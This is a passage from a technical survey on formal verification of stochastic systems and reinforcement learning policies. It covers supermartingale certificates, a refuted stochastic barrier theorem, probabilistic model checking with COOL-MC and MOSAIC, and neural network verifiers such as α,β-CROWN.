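For the walker, let u be the probability of stepping up. The expected value of ((1 − u)/u)ˣ stays the same after each step, whatever u is. At the hazard, the function is at least (7/3)⁵ if u is at most 0.3, so the risk is at most 1.4% for every such walker. Similarly, if an engineer knows only that a fast step in the robot's doorway crashes with a probability between 0.02 and 0.04, a certificate can prove that the risk is at most 4% for the whole range.

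Mallik and Žikelić also wrote a program that searches for such certificates. It handles only polynomials, so it cannot find the walker's exponential functions. They tested it on a one-dimensional random walk with one or two unknown parameters, a far narrower class of systems than the theorem covers. The program had to separate the parameter values for which some policy reaches a target with probability 0.9 from those for which no policy can exceed that probability. In one of three variants, neither of the two solvers they tried could reduce the undecided share of the parameter range to 12.5% within 15 minutes.

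The assumed range might also not contain the true value, which is one reason to monitor a certificate while the system runs. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) studies this kind of monitoring.

### Reaching a goal safely

A robot can satisfy every safety requirement by never leaving its charging dock, so proving it safe doesn't prove that it will complete its task. In *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022) define a certificate for tasks in which the system must reach a target without first entering an unsafe state. For a required success probability of at least p, they set K = 1/(1 − p), keep the first three conditions and make the fourth stricter. Outside the target, wherever V is at most K, its expected next value must be lower than its current value by at least some fixed ε > 0.

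The strict decrease rules out the robot that stays in its dock, because V stays constant when the system stands still. The safety conditions alone would allow this. In the proof, Žikelić and colleagues freeze a run when it reaches the target or when V reaches K. A nonnegative supermartingale converges with probability 1, and V cannot converge while it keeps losing ε per step on average, so the run eventually freezes with probability 1. The chance that V ever reaches K is at most 1/K = 1 − p, so the run reaches the target with probability at least p.

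Suppose the walker, with the original probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, also has to get ten steps below the start. The function 4ˣ no longer works because its average stays constant. The function 3ˣ decreases by about 13% per step on average, since 0.8/3 + 0.2 · 3 ≈ 0.867. Between the target and the hazard, this is an average decrease of at least about 0.000007 per step, which serves as ε. At the hazard the function equals 243, so the walker reaches the target first with probability at least 242/243, or 99.6%. The guarantee is slightly weaker than the 1/1024 bound on the risk alone, but it also covers reaching the target.

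With no target and ε = 0, the conditions reduce to those of stochastic barrier functions, an older type of safety certificate. Žikelić and colleagues exclude p = 1 when unsafe states exist, because K would be infinite. They represent V as a neural network, so a program has to check the inequalities over the whole state space.

### Requirements that never end

Some requirements can never be completed, such as the office robot's duty to keep visiting two offices forever. Verification tools translate each such requirement into an automaton that follows the run, and define success using pairs of state sets (A, B), known as Streett pairs. A run succeeds if, for each pair, it visits A only finitely often or visits B infinitely often. For example, if A is "battery low" and B is "charging", the robot may run low infinitely often only if it also recharges infinitely often.

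Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2024), in *Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales*, introduced the first supermartingale certificate for all requirements of this kind, which include every formula of linear temporal logic. Kura and Unno (2025), in *A Hierarchy of Supermartingales for ω-Regular Verification*, give a compact definition. A Streett supermartingale is a nonnegative function r with two positive constants, ε and M. Its expected next value is

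- at most r(s) − ε if s lies in A but not in B,
- at most r(s) + M if s lies in B,
- at most r(s) in every other state.

The expected value of r falls by ε at each visit to A and can rise only at a visit to B. Because r never goes below zero, there cannot be infinitely many visits to A if the visits to B stop. The requirement therefore holds with probability 1. A formula with several pairs needs one such function for each pair.

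Abate, Giacobbe and Roy also give an algorithm that computes a policy together with its certificate. It finds a solution whenever one exists in the polynomial form the user has chosen, provided the expected next values are also polynomials.

### When the rules miss a true statement

A system can satisfy a Streett requirement with probability 1 and still have no Streett supermartingale. Abate, Ichtchenko and colleagues illustrate this with a casino that lends without limit. A gambler starts with $1 and wins or loses $1 on each toss. The coin is fair while the gambler is solvent, but in debt the chance of winning drops below one half, say to 45%. With a fair coin, the gambler eventually falls into debt. From a debt of $1, the chance of ever becoming solvent again is 0.45/0.55, or 82%, so each spell of debt has at least an 18% chance of lasting forever. The gambler therefore ends up permanently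 in debt with probability 1.

No Streett supermartingale proves this, because the expected time until a solvent gambler falls into debt is infinite. A function that decreases by ε at each solvent step would therefore need an infinite starting value. Kura and Unno had already given a complete rule, but their functions can take probability distributions as values, which makes the search hard to automate.

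Abate, Ichtchenko and colleagues keep ordinary numbers and split the proof into parts. First they look for a region from which the chance of returning to A stays below some number less than 1. In the casino this region is debt, and a safety certificate proves the 82% bound. They then show that the run keeps reaching either B or this region. Under the rule they borrow for this step, the function must never rise on average, though it need not fall, and from each level it must have some minimum chance of dropping by some minimum amount. The solvent gambler's wealth plus one satisfies this rule because a fair toss leaves the average unchanged and lowers the value by 1 half the time. If the requirement holds with a probability below 1, a further safety certificate bounds the chance of leaving the part of the state space where this argument applies.

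The resulting rule is complete for Markov chains with countably many states. If a requirement holds with probability 1, a certificate exists, and if it holds with a smaller probability, certificates exist that come as close to that probability as desired. The decomposition also applies to systems with uncountably many states, such as a robot with real-valued positions and speeds, but completeness remains open there because nobody has a complete rule for showing that the run reaches the region. It is also open whether the result extends to MDPs, in which the policy is still to be chosen. Completeness guarantees only that the functions exist and provides no method for finding them.

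### Value functions as certificates

Reinforcement learning already computes functions over states, such as a policy's value function V. This function gives the expected total reward from each state, with the reward after t steps multiplied by γᵗ for a discount factor γ below 1. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under a suitable reward, V yields a Streett supermartingale.

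Their first theorem pays a reward of 1 for every step in a set U and 0 elsewhere. U contains all of B, together with all states from which the policy will never visit A or B again. The theorem has three further hypotheses:

- The run starts in a set I of states and never leaves it.
- From every state in I, the policy reaches U with probability 1.
- From states in A but not in B, the expected time to reach U has a common upper bound H.

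Under these hypotheses, W = 1/(1 − γ) − V is a Streett supermartingale for the pair (A, B). A run with reward 1 at every step has a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ), so W is the expected discounted number of steps with reward 0. Outside U the current reward is 0, so the expected next value is V(s)/γ. This is larger than V(s), so W falls on average. Because of the bound H, the average drop is at least (1 − γ)γᴴ⁻¹ in the states of A outside B.

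In one of their examples, a system halves its position at each step and adds a random disturbance of at most 0.1. It starts at 100 and must settle between −1 and 1 without first dropping below −1, which takes seven steps. With γ = 0.99, W is about 6.79 at the start, 5.85 one step later, and 0 once the system has settled.

The second hypothesis is that the policy meets the requirement, so the theorem cannot be used to prove that the policy is safe. If the policy does meet it, the theorem shows where to look for a certificate. An engineer proves safety by checking the inequalities for W directly. A W that satisfies them is valid however it was found, even if nobody can confirm the theorem's hypotheses.

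The reward is sometimes hard to write down. For "visit T again and again", U is T. For other requirements, the designer has to know from which states the policy will never visit A or B again, which the authors consider generally unrealistic. Their second theorem avoids this by rewarding visits to B and penalising visits to the rest of A, with discounting only in those states. However, the reward must exceed the penalty by a factor that depends on the average number of visits the policy makes to A before it reaches B. The designer therefore has to estimate this factor, which is about 8.4 in the example above, before choosing the reward.

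For a plain safety requirement, the theorems contribute little. The set I must then exclude every bad state, and showing that the run never leaves such a set already proves safety. Abate, Contro and colleagues do not address how to find I. Their certificates can also prove only that a requirement holds with probability 1, so the delivery robot, which crashes in 2% of runs at best, cannot have one for "never crash".

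They tested the theorems on a slippery maze of 20 by 20 cells, where a move goes in the intended direction with probability 2/3 and sideways otherwise. For each of eight temporal-logic requirements, they took one policy that satisfies it with probability 1 and one that does not. They computed the value functions exactly by solving linear equations and checked the inequalities in every reachable state. All certificates for the good policies passed and all those for the bad ones failed. These results agreed with the model checker PRISM, which computed success probabilities between 2% and 83% for the bad policies.

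These tests confirm the algebra in models that a model checker can handle anyway. They used no neural network and no value function estimated from samples. An estimated value function contains errors, and the paper leaves open how to diagnose and correct them when a certificate fails its check.

### A safety theorem that turned out to be false

In *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems*, Clark (2020) published a theorem meant to guarantee, with probability 1, that a continuous-time system with random noise stays safe forever. It uses a function h that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge, and it requires the controller to keep the average rate of change of h at or above −h. Without noise, the same condition on the actual rate of change keeps the system safe, because h must fall more slowly as the system nears the edge. It therefore shrinks at most exponentially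 and never reaches zero.

*Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (Clark and Fan, 2023) refutes the claim that these functions guarantee safety with probability 1, using a simple example. The position x follows Brownian motion, a continuous random walk with no drift, and the safe region is x ≥ 0, with h(x) = x. The average rate of change of h is 0, which is never below −x in the safe region, so the barrier condition holds. But starting from x = 1 with standard noise, the position crosses zero within one unit of time with probability 32%, and within 100 units with probability 92%.

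The error lay in a proof by induction, which divided time at the moments when h crosses a chosen level and showed that the claim holds on each interval between crossings. The proof assumed that these intervals together cover all of time. But once Brownian motion touches a level, it crosses that level infinitely often within any length of time, however short, so the induction never gets past that moment. The paper by So and colleagues lists five later works that had used the guarantee.

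They also prove that reciprocal barrier functions, which grow to infinity at the edge of the safe region, can replace it and give safety with probability 1. The original proof for these functions relied on the same induction and needed a new argument. This guarantee requires a much stronger controller. As long as the noise persists near the edge, the average push back toward safety has to grow without limit there, roughly in proportion to 1/h. If the push grows only like 1/√h, it is still unlimited, but the system reaches the edge with positive probability. Real motors have a maximum force, so they cannot provide the required push.

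The false claim does not arise with discrete-time supermartingale certificates, because their bound 1/K is zero only if K is infinite. For specifications that require certainty, Mallik and Žikelić suggest classical barrier functions, which must exclude the bad states under every possible disturbance.

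## Model checking of trained policies

A certificate function can prove that a trained policy is safe, but it has to be found first. If the environment is a finite MDP, a model checker can instead compute the policy's risk directly.

### From a network to a Markov chain

A program feeds the starting state to the network and records the action it returns. It finds the possible next states for only that action, adds them to a Markov chain with their probabilities, and repeats these steps for each new state. It stops exploring from any state where the outcome being checked is already decided, such as a crash. When there are no new states left, it passes the chain to a model checker such as PRISM or Storm, which solves the risk equations for a fixed policy.

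This procedure avoids the NP-hard problem of verifying a network over a whole region of inputs, because it needs only one ordinary evaluation of the network at each of finitely many points. The computation required therefore depends much more on the number of reachable states than on the number of layers and weights.

Suppose a robot starts in one corner of an empty 10-by-10 grid and has to reach the opposite corner. It can try to move in four directions. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the robot where it is. The MDP has 100 states. If the trained network steers the robot along one wall and then the next, the robot visits only 19 squares, so the chain has 19 states with at most two transitions each. The network's choices on the other 81 squares don't affect the result.

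The saving depends on how much of the world the policy controls. If a person also wanders the floor, the MDP has 10,000 states and the chain has up to 1,900, because the person may be anywhere whatever the robot does. If the wheels sometimes slip sideways, the robot could end up on any of the 100 squares. The chain then has as many states as the MDP but fewer transitions, because it keeps one action per state instead of four.

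### COOL-MC

*COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) connects Storm to OpenAI Gym, a widely used interface for training reinforcement learning agents. An engineer describes the environment once, in PRISM's modelling language, for both training and verification. Storm calls the network for each state it reaches while building the chain.

A later paper, *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026), applies the tool to the maintenance of three bridges over 20 years. Each bridge has a condition rating from 9 (excellent) to 0 (failed). Every year the policy chooses whether to do nothing to each bridge, carry out minor or major maintenance, or replace it, within a shared budget that refills every four years. The policy is a neural network with four hidden layers of 512 units each.

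The full MDP has 156,579 states and 50.9 million transitions. The chain for the trained policy has 27,856 states and 227,468 transitions, less than half a percent of the MDP's transitions. Most of this reduction comes from dropping actions, because the MDP offers up to 63 affordable combinations of repairs in each state. Building and checking the chain took 51 seconds. Under the trained policy, the probability that at least one bridge fails is 3.55%, although Storm's analysis of the full MDP shows that some policy avoids failure. Gross made up many of the deterioration rates, so the 3.55% applies to the model, not to real bridges.

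The calculation also covers events that are too rare for simulation. The policy exhausts its budget with probability 0.00000117, or about once in 850,000 simulated runs. Because rebuilding the chain takes little computation, an engineer can also test how the policy performs with poorer information. When Gross rounded the condition of the first bridge to three coarse grades before passing it to the network, the risk of failure barely changed, from 3.547% to 3.542%.

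The chain does not always have fewer states. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) uses a public benchmark that groups the records of about 17,000 intensive-care patients into 716 conditions, with 25 combinations of fluids and blood-pressure drugs as actions. Patients can arrive in any condition, so the chain keeps all 717 states, including an artificial starting state, and only the number of transitions falls, from 112,821 to 35,045.

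### Policies that act at random

Many training algorithms produce a network that returns a probability for each action. The original COOL-MC handled such a network by always taking the likeliest action. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, include every action that has a positive probability and average over them:

P(s, s′) = Σ π(a | s) · P(s, a, s′),

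where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, and the sum runs over all actions.

In their example, an agent in position A goes up with probability 0.3 and down with probability 0.7. Going up leads to B with probability 0.2 and to C with probability 0.8, while going down leads to C with probability 0.4 and to D with probability 0.6. The chain therefore moves from A to B with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, to C with probability 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.52, and to D with probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. If B were a crash, checking only the most likely action, down, would give a crash probability of 0 instead of 0.06.

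Gross and Spieker compared the two methods on simplified games. They also used Storm to analyse the full MDP, which gives the highest probability any policy could achieve. Each cell shows the probability, the number of states and the total time.

| Question | Likeliest action only | Policy as trained | Full MDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: does the chicken ever get across? | 70%; 123; 2.5 s | 70%; 496; 11 s | 100%; 496; 0.06 s |
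| Crazy Climber: does the climber ever collide? | 0%; 8,192; 146 s | 100%; 40,960; 1,313 s | 100%; 40,960; 0.4 s |
| Avoidance: is there a collision within 100 steps? | 84%; 625; 1.5 s | 84%; 15,625; 1,325 s | 100%; 15,625; 2 s |

In Crazy Climber, a network that always takes the most likely action never leads to a collision, but if the same network chooses actions randomly, a collision is certain in the long run. Each result applies only to that version of the policy, so an engineer has to check the version that will run.

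Building a chain also has much less benefit for the random policies. They can reach every state of the MDP in all three games, so only the number of transitions falls, by about 30% in Crazy Climber. The chain takes far longer to build than the MDP because Storm has to query the network in every state. The model checking takes negligible time.

Gross and Spieker do not give a model size at which their 16-gigabyte machine runs out of memory. They argue only that the full MDP would exhaust the memory sooner because it has more transitions. In the bridge study, Storm handled an MDP with 50.9 million transitions with the same amount of memory. Time may well be the tighter limit, since a chain with a million states would take about nine hours at the pace of the Crazy Climber test.

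### One policy in one model

The result of such a check is a probability for one fixed network in one model, up to a small numerical error. Further training changes the network, so the result no longer applies. If the network chooses an unavailable action, COOL-MC substitutes the first available one in alphabetical order. The guarantee covers the network together with this rule, so the deployed system needs the same rule.

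Testing the network state by state is a poor substitute for checking the chain, as the newest work with the tool illustrates. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, Gross (2026) had language models write the weights of small networks directly as numbers, without training. In one task, a taxi on a 5-by-5 grid must complete two jobs and refuel on the way. Until both jobs are done, the taxi must never have less than 4 units of fuel while carrying a passenger.

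In one run, the first network chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of the states but met the requirement with probability 1. The language model then corrected the weights using a list of the network's mistakes, which raised the share to 98.4% but lowered the probability of meeting the requirement to 0. The percentage includes many states that the taxi never enters, while a single wrong action on its route can make every run fail. Storm detected the failure, and after one more round of corrections the network met the requirement again.

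A small change to the model can also overturn the result. Gross took six networks that complete two jobs with probability 1 and checked them, unchanged, in a model with three jobs. Four completed all three jobs with probability 1, and the other two did so with probability 0. The first check could not detect these failures because the two-job model ends before the states where they occur.

A policy can be optimal in a model and still be questionable. The sepsis policy saves 87.5% of patients in the model, the highest proportion any policy can achieve there. But Gross found that in 93.4% of the states its choice depends most on the dose of fluids given in the previous four hours, and much less on the patient's current condition. This may be a shortcut that works only in the model, whose probabilities come from hospital records from 2001 to 2012. The benchmark's creators warn against using it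 to guide medical practice.

COOL-MC handles only finite models with a finite list of actions, and only policies without memory. An engineer can work around the memory limit by adding relevant parts of the past to the state, but this makes the model larger. The environment must also be available as a PRISM model, but most popular benchmarks exist only as simulators that do not list transition probabilities.

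The main argument for the method is that it still works when the full MDP is too large to build. The studies of bridges, sepsis, taxis and games do not test this case, because Storm solved the full MDP in each of them. The largest taxi model has 16,496 states, and Storm can compute an optimal policy for models of that size without a neural network.

### Continuous states

A pendulum's angle and speed are real numbers, so a program cannot query the network in every state. The policy produces only finitely many runs from a single starting state within a fixed number of steps, but checking it is difficult because the starting states form a continuous range.

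*Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) introduced MOSAIC, a method that groups states into boxes, each defined by a range for every variable. The paper's policies always pick the same action in a given state, and the randomness comes from faults, which make each action run twice with probability 0.2.

For each box, MOSAIC determines which actions the network chooses. To check a given action, it adds a layer to the network. The layer's output is negative exactly where the network picks that action, and MOSAIC computes upper and lower bounds on this output over the box. The network picks the action everywhere in the box if the upper bound is below zero, and nowhere in the box if the lower bound is above zero. Otherwise, MOSAIC splits the box in half along its longest side and repeats the check on each half.

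Next, the method computes a box that encloses all possible next states for each piece, with and without the fault. The boxes become the states of an abstraction, a finite MDP in which the pieces of a box are its choices. PRISM then computes the highest probability of failure over all these choices. Bacci and Parker prove that this probability is an upper bound on the true risk, because every real run corresponds to some sequence of choices. Splitting the starting boxes tightens the bound.

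MOSAIC was applied to a pendulum and to a pole balanced on a cart, with networks of three layers of 64 units, and reached a horizon of seven time steps in both cases. The pendulum analysis used about 225,000 abstract states and took 50 minutes, and the cart analysis used about 75,000 and took 30 minutes. For some ranges of starting states, the upper bound on the probability of failure was zero, which proves that the controller cannot fail from there within seven steps.

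### Working one region by hand

If the policy chooses actions probabilistically, the action probabilities vary between states within a box. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) therefore uses an interval MDP, a robust MDP with lower and upper bounds on the probability of each transition.

Take a robot that is between 1 and 2 metres from a wall. At each step it either waits or advances 1.5 metres, and it crashes if it advances from less than 1.5 metres away. Its network has a single ReLU unit, h = ReLU(d − 1), where d is the distance to the wall. It gives "advance" a score of 4h − 3 and "wait" a score of 0. The usual softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, so the robot advances with probability

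e^(4h − 3) / (e^(4h − 3) + 1).

Over the whole region, h runs from 0 to 1 and the score from −3 to 1, so the probability of advancing lies between 4.7% and 73.1%. Advancing moves the region to between −0.5 and 0.5 metres, which includes positions inside the wall. The method treats a region as failed if any of its states has failed, so the upper bound on the risk of failing in one step is 73.1%.

This bound is far too high, because the robot is most likely to advance when it has room to do so. Splitting the region at 1.5 metres gives a tighter bound. In the near half, the score is at most −1, so the robot advances, and crashes, with probability at most 26.9%. In the far half, advancing is safe, so the risk of one step is zero. The model checker returns the larger value, 26.9%, which is the smallest bound that holds for the whole region.

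For two steps, the bound in the near half is 0.269 + 0.731 × 0.269 = 46.6%, because a robot that waits on the first step faces the same danger on the second. A robot that advances from the far half ends up within half a metre of the wall, where the network still advances with probability 4.7%. The two-step risk from the far half is therefore at most 0.731 × 0.047 = 3.4%.

The interval model does not provide a matching lower bound on the risk. Using the lowest probability of advancing in the undivided region would give a risk of 4.7%, but a robot 1.8 metres from the wall cannot crash in one step. Bacci and Parker also warn that the value computed from the lowest probabilities is not necessarily a lower bound, and they suggest using it only to decide where to refine the abstraction.

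In a real network, many ReLU units interact, and finding the range of each score is an optimisation problem. Bacci and Parker solve it by mixed-integer linear programming, with one yes-or-no variable for each unit, though other output-bounding algorithms could also work. Their method bounds an action's probability from above by combining that action's highest score with the lowest scores of the others. The resulting interval is safe, but it can be too wide because these scores may not all occur in the same state.

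The program keeps splitting a region until the interval for every action is narrower than a chosen limit. It samples 1,000 states to decide where to split. An unlucky sample can lead to a poor split and more computation, but it cannot make the final bound wrong.

### Results on three control problems

Bacci and Parker tested the method on a ball that a paddle must keep bouncing, a car that must not hit the car in front, and an inverted pendulum. The networks had two hidden layers of 32 or 64 units. The table shows some of the settings they tried. "Merged" means that the program saved work by absorbing a new region into an older one that contains it.

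| Problem | Steps | Regions | Abstract states | Risk at most | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, narrow range of starts | 20 | rectangles, merged | 411 | 0% | 1 |
| Ball, wide range of starts | 20 | rectangles, merged | 7,796 | 63% | 30 |
| Ball, wide range of starts | 20 | octagons, merged | 6,273 | 0% | 33 |
| Car, coarse intervals | 7 | rectangles, merged | 3,776 | 62% | 29 |
| Car, finer intervals | 7 | octagons | 16,899 | 3.1% | 152 |
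| Pendulum | 6 | rectangles, merged | 14,726 | 5.7% | 71 |

For the ball with a wide range of initial states, merging rectangles gives an upper bound of 63% on the probability that it stops bouncing within 20 steps, while merging octagons gives a bound of zero in about the same time. Using rectangles without merging lowers the bound to 0.6%, but the run takes 91 minutes instead of 30. A finer abstraction lowers the bound on the car's risk from 62% to 3.1%. Because there is no lower bound, the car's true risk could be anywhere from 0 to 3.1%.

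These horizons were typically the longest that the program could handle within three hours on a computer with 64 gigabytes of memory. Most of the running time went into building the abstraction. A guarantee for six or seven steps does not extend to a longer run. The method also has to track only two to four variables in these problems. In 2021, Bacci and Parker also published a method with Mirco Giacobbe that covers unlimited time, but it does not calculate probabilities.

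### Combining different kinds of verification

In *Prediction and Control of Stochastic Agents Using Formal Methods*, Raviv and colleagues (2023) propose using ordinary model checkers, which ignore probabilities, to find better actions (control), and the probabilistic model checker PRISM to calculate how likely the agent is to succeed (prediction).

The procedure interrupts training at intervals and fixes a policy that takes the best-rated action in each state. An ordinary model checker tests whether this policy reaches the goal from every starting state. If it does not, the checker returns a counterexample, a run that breaks the requirement, which the training algorithm uses as guidance. PRISM then computes the probability that the agent reaches the goal, and the cycle repeats until that probability is high enough.

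Raviv and colleagues tested the idea on Frozen Lake, a game in which an agent must cross slippery ice without falling into holes, using grids of 10 by 10 and 20 by 20 squares. Ordinary training almost never produced an agent that reached the goal, and guidance from the model checker raised the success rate considerably. However, the agents stored their values in a table, so the experiment does not show that the procedure works for neural networks. Raviv and colleagues describe the work as in its initial stages.

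*Dependability Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning based Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (Dong, Zhao and Huang, University of Liverpool, 2022) applies model checking to a small wheeled robot for which no complete model exists. The robot's neural network steers by laser distance readings. The researchers grouped the robot's possible situations into five risk levels, from "more than 3 metres from any obstacle" to "crashed". They recorded about 300 runs and estimated the probability of moving from one level to another as the share of departures from the first level that led to the second. For example, if the robot left a level 200 times and 10 of these moves led to a crash, the estimated probability of a crash from that level would be 5%.

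PRISM uses the resulting chain to calculate the probability of finishing without a crash, along with measures such as how often the robot recovers from the most dangerous level. Dong and colleagues report that ordinary training did not improve these measures, so they call for training objectives designed to improve them.

The calculation is exact for the chain, but the chain is an estimate, and the study reports no confidence intervals for it. The five levels also discard information. A robot 1.5 metres from a wall is at the same level whether it is driving toward the wall or away from it, although it is much more likely to crash in the first case.

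This first study uses recorded runs and does not analyse the network. The group added that analysis in *Reachability Verification Based Reliability Assessment for Deep Reinforcement Learning Controlled Robotics* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). For each task, a verification tool encloses the states that the robot can reach when its observations are slightly wrong, and checks whether they are all safe. The method then combines the results, weighting each task by how often it occurs. If the tool could prove safety only for tasks that make up 90% of the robot's work, the other 10% would count against its reliability. The overall reliability figure depends on the list of tasks and their frequencies, which an engineer has to estimate for each place where the robot will work. Dong and colleagues also ran experiments on real robots.

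## Comparative tests of neural network verifiers

Bacci and Parker's methods need a program that bounds a network's outputs over a whole region of inputs. Researchers call such programs neural network verifiers and compare them in yearly competitions. A verifier proves that no input in the region produces a forbidden output, returns a counterexample, or runs out of time. It is sound if everything it claims to prove is true, and complete if it always settles the question given enough time.

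### From exact solving to branch and bound

Suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1 and two hidden units that each compute ReLU(x). The output is the first unit minus the second, so it is always 0. A verifier has to prove that the output never exceeds 0.1.

An exact solver writes the network as linear equations plus one condition per ReLU unit, adds the requirement that the output exceeds 0.1, and searches for a solution. Each unit is either active (passing its input on) or inactive, which gives four linear problems. None has a solution, so the claim holds. Larger networks have too many cases to list, so Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues introduced in 2017, first solves the linear equations without the ReLU conditions. It then repairs violated conditions one at a time, and splits a unit into its two cases only when the repairs keep failing. Marabou is the successor to Reluplex.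 In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue that exact solvers scale poorly because they make little use of the parallel computing power of graphics processors (GPUs).

Interval bounds take much less computation. Each of the two hidden units outputs a number between 0 and 1, so their difference lies between −1 and 1. This bound is correct but proves nothing useful, because the calculation ignores that both units receive the same input.

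Linear bounds preserve that fact by enclosing each unit between two straight lines in x. On this region, ReLU(x) lies below (x + 1)/2 and above αx for any slope α between 0 and 1. The output is therefore at most (x + 1)/2 − αx. With α = 0, this bound reaches 1, no better than the interval bound. With α = ½, it equals ½ for every x, and by symmetry the output is at least −½. The program alpha-beta-CROWN (α,β-CROWN) searches for good slopes automatically, hence the "alpha" in its name.

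In a deeper network, bound propagation works backwards from the output. *GEAR* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the program replaces each unit with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the unit's coefficient, until only the inputs remain. A linear function over a box takes its smallest value at a corner determined by the signs of its coefficients, so finding that value needs no optimisation.

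A bound of ½ still does not prove that the output stays below 0.1. Branch and bound splits the region and bounds each part separately. Both units output 0 when x ≤ 0 and x when x ≥ 0, so the linear bounds give x − x = 0 on the right half, and one split completes the proof. Interval bounds on the right half still range from −1 to 1, and they would need ten pieces of width 0.1 to prove the same result.

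With thousands of inputs, it is often better to split on whether a unit is active. In the case where the first unit is active, the output is at least x − (x + 1)/2 = (x − 1)/2, which falls to −1 at x = −1. But the first unit is active only if x ≥ 0, so subtracting βx for any β ≥ 0 still leaves a valid lower bound. With β = ½, the bound is −½ everywhere. This multiplier is the "beta", and it adds the split's condition to the bound.

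According to Li and colleagues, α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of subregions at once on a GPU. Zhou and colleagues tested the same approach, which gives up tight bounds in order to compute many bounds quickly, on general optimisation problems. Their solver handled 421 of 505 problems within three minutes each, compared with 401 for the commercial solver Gurobi. They expect their solver to have an advantage on highly nonlinear problems with a small or moderate number of variables, rather than on large structured models.

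The survey by Marzari and colleagues reports similar results for trained policies. Many tools took about the same time on a standard aircraft benchmark, but on other reinforcement learning tasks, bound propagation outperformed exact solving as the number of properties grew.

### Accepting a small error

The lines around a unit fit more tightly when its input has a narrower range. In *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025) estimate these ranges from samples instead of proving them. If a unit's provable range is −1 to 1 but its sampled range is 0.2 to 0.8, the program can treat the unit as active, which makes its lines exact. Their method, PT-LiRPA, improved robustness certificates by factors of up to 3.31 and 2.26 over related work. It also gave answers with at least 99% confidence on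 competition problems that formal verifiers could not solve. However, a rare input that pushes a unit outside its sampled range can invalidate the bound.

Sampling helps even more when an engineer wants to know where a policy fails, not just whether it does. Enumeration methods search a region for all the inputs that produce a given output. An engineer can use these inputs to decide where to collect more training data or to build a shield. Solving this problem exactly is #P-hard, so it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a 3SAT formula.

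Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, compare an exact method with three approximate ones that describe the inputs as a collection of boxes:

- PREMAP uses linear bounds and splitting, and keeps only boxes that provably contain nothing but the wanted inputs.
- ε-ProVe also splits the region repeatedly, but accepts boxes on the evidence of samples.
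- RF-ProVe, the paper's new method, labels 20,000 random inputs by running the network on them and trains many small decision trees on the results. Each tree divides the region into boxes. The program takes the boxes that appear to contain only wanted inputs and tests them with fresh samples.

The number of fresh samples per box is n = ln δ / ln R, where R is the required share of wanted inputs and δ is the accepted chance of error. For R = 99.5% and δ = 0.1%, this gives 1,379. If fewer than 99.5% of the inputs in a box were wanted, all 1,379 samples would pass with a probability below 0.995¹³⁷⁹, or about 0.1%.

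This calculation covers only one box, and a program that tests 1,000 boxes has 1,000 chances to accept a bad one. To be 99.9% confident that it accepts none, the program needs about 2,760 samples per box, which still takes little compute.

The table shows results for four tasks, reproduced from a survey by Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini. VCAS issues climb and descent advice to avoid aircraft collisions, CartPole balances a pole on a cart, LunarLander lands a spacecraft, and Dubins rejoin brings an aircraft back into formation. In each task, the wanted inputs are those for which the network picks a particular action or pair of actions. Coverage is the share of these inputs that lies inside the boxes, and error is the share of the boxes' volume that contains other inputs.

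| Task | Method | Boxes | Coverage | Error | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | Exact | 131 | 100% | 0% | 6,352 |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 |
| VCAS | ε-ProVe | 122 | 90.5% | 0.02% | 0.65 |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 |
| CartPole | PREMAP | 66 | 75.5% | 0% | 32 |
| CartPole | ε-ProVe | 72 | 76.5% | 0.27% | 2 |
| CartPole | RF-ProVe | 22 | 76.8% | 0.3% | 4.5 |
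| LunarLander | PREMAP | 97 | 75.1% | 0% | 85 |
| LunarLander | ε-ProVe | 440 | 76.5% | 0.5% | 12 |
| LunarLander | RF-ProVe | 42 | 75.6% | 0.3% | 59 |
| Dubins rejoin | PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 |
| Dubins rejoin | ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 |
| Dubins rejoin | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 |

On VCAS, the time drops from 6,352 seconds to 0.3 for two reasons. Giving up the last tenth of the coverage makes the computation about 500 times faster, since PREMAP takes 12.8 seconds and still proves every box correct. Giving up proof makes it about 40 times faster again. On LunarLander, giving up proof makes RF-ProVe only 1.4 times faster than PREMAP. RF-ProVe's clearest advantage is on Dubins rejoin, where it alone reached the 90% target and ε-ProVe ran into memory problems.

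Without the fresh samples, the error rose from 0.3% to about 3.5% on LunarLander and Dubins rejoin, but only to 0.39% on CartPole.

Whether such a result is good enough depends on how the boxes are used. If they mark unsafe inputs for a shield to avoid, the 0.06% error causes only a few false alarms. The more serious problem is that the boxes miss a tenth of the unsafe inputs, a gap that PREMAP's proofs do not close either. If the boxes mark safe inputs, missing a tenth of them only makes the system more cautious, but the 0.06% error is dangerous because those inputs are unsafe and treated as safe. All these percentages also measure volume, and a running policy may spend most of its time in a small part of the region, so the error rate in use may be different.

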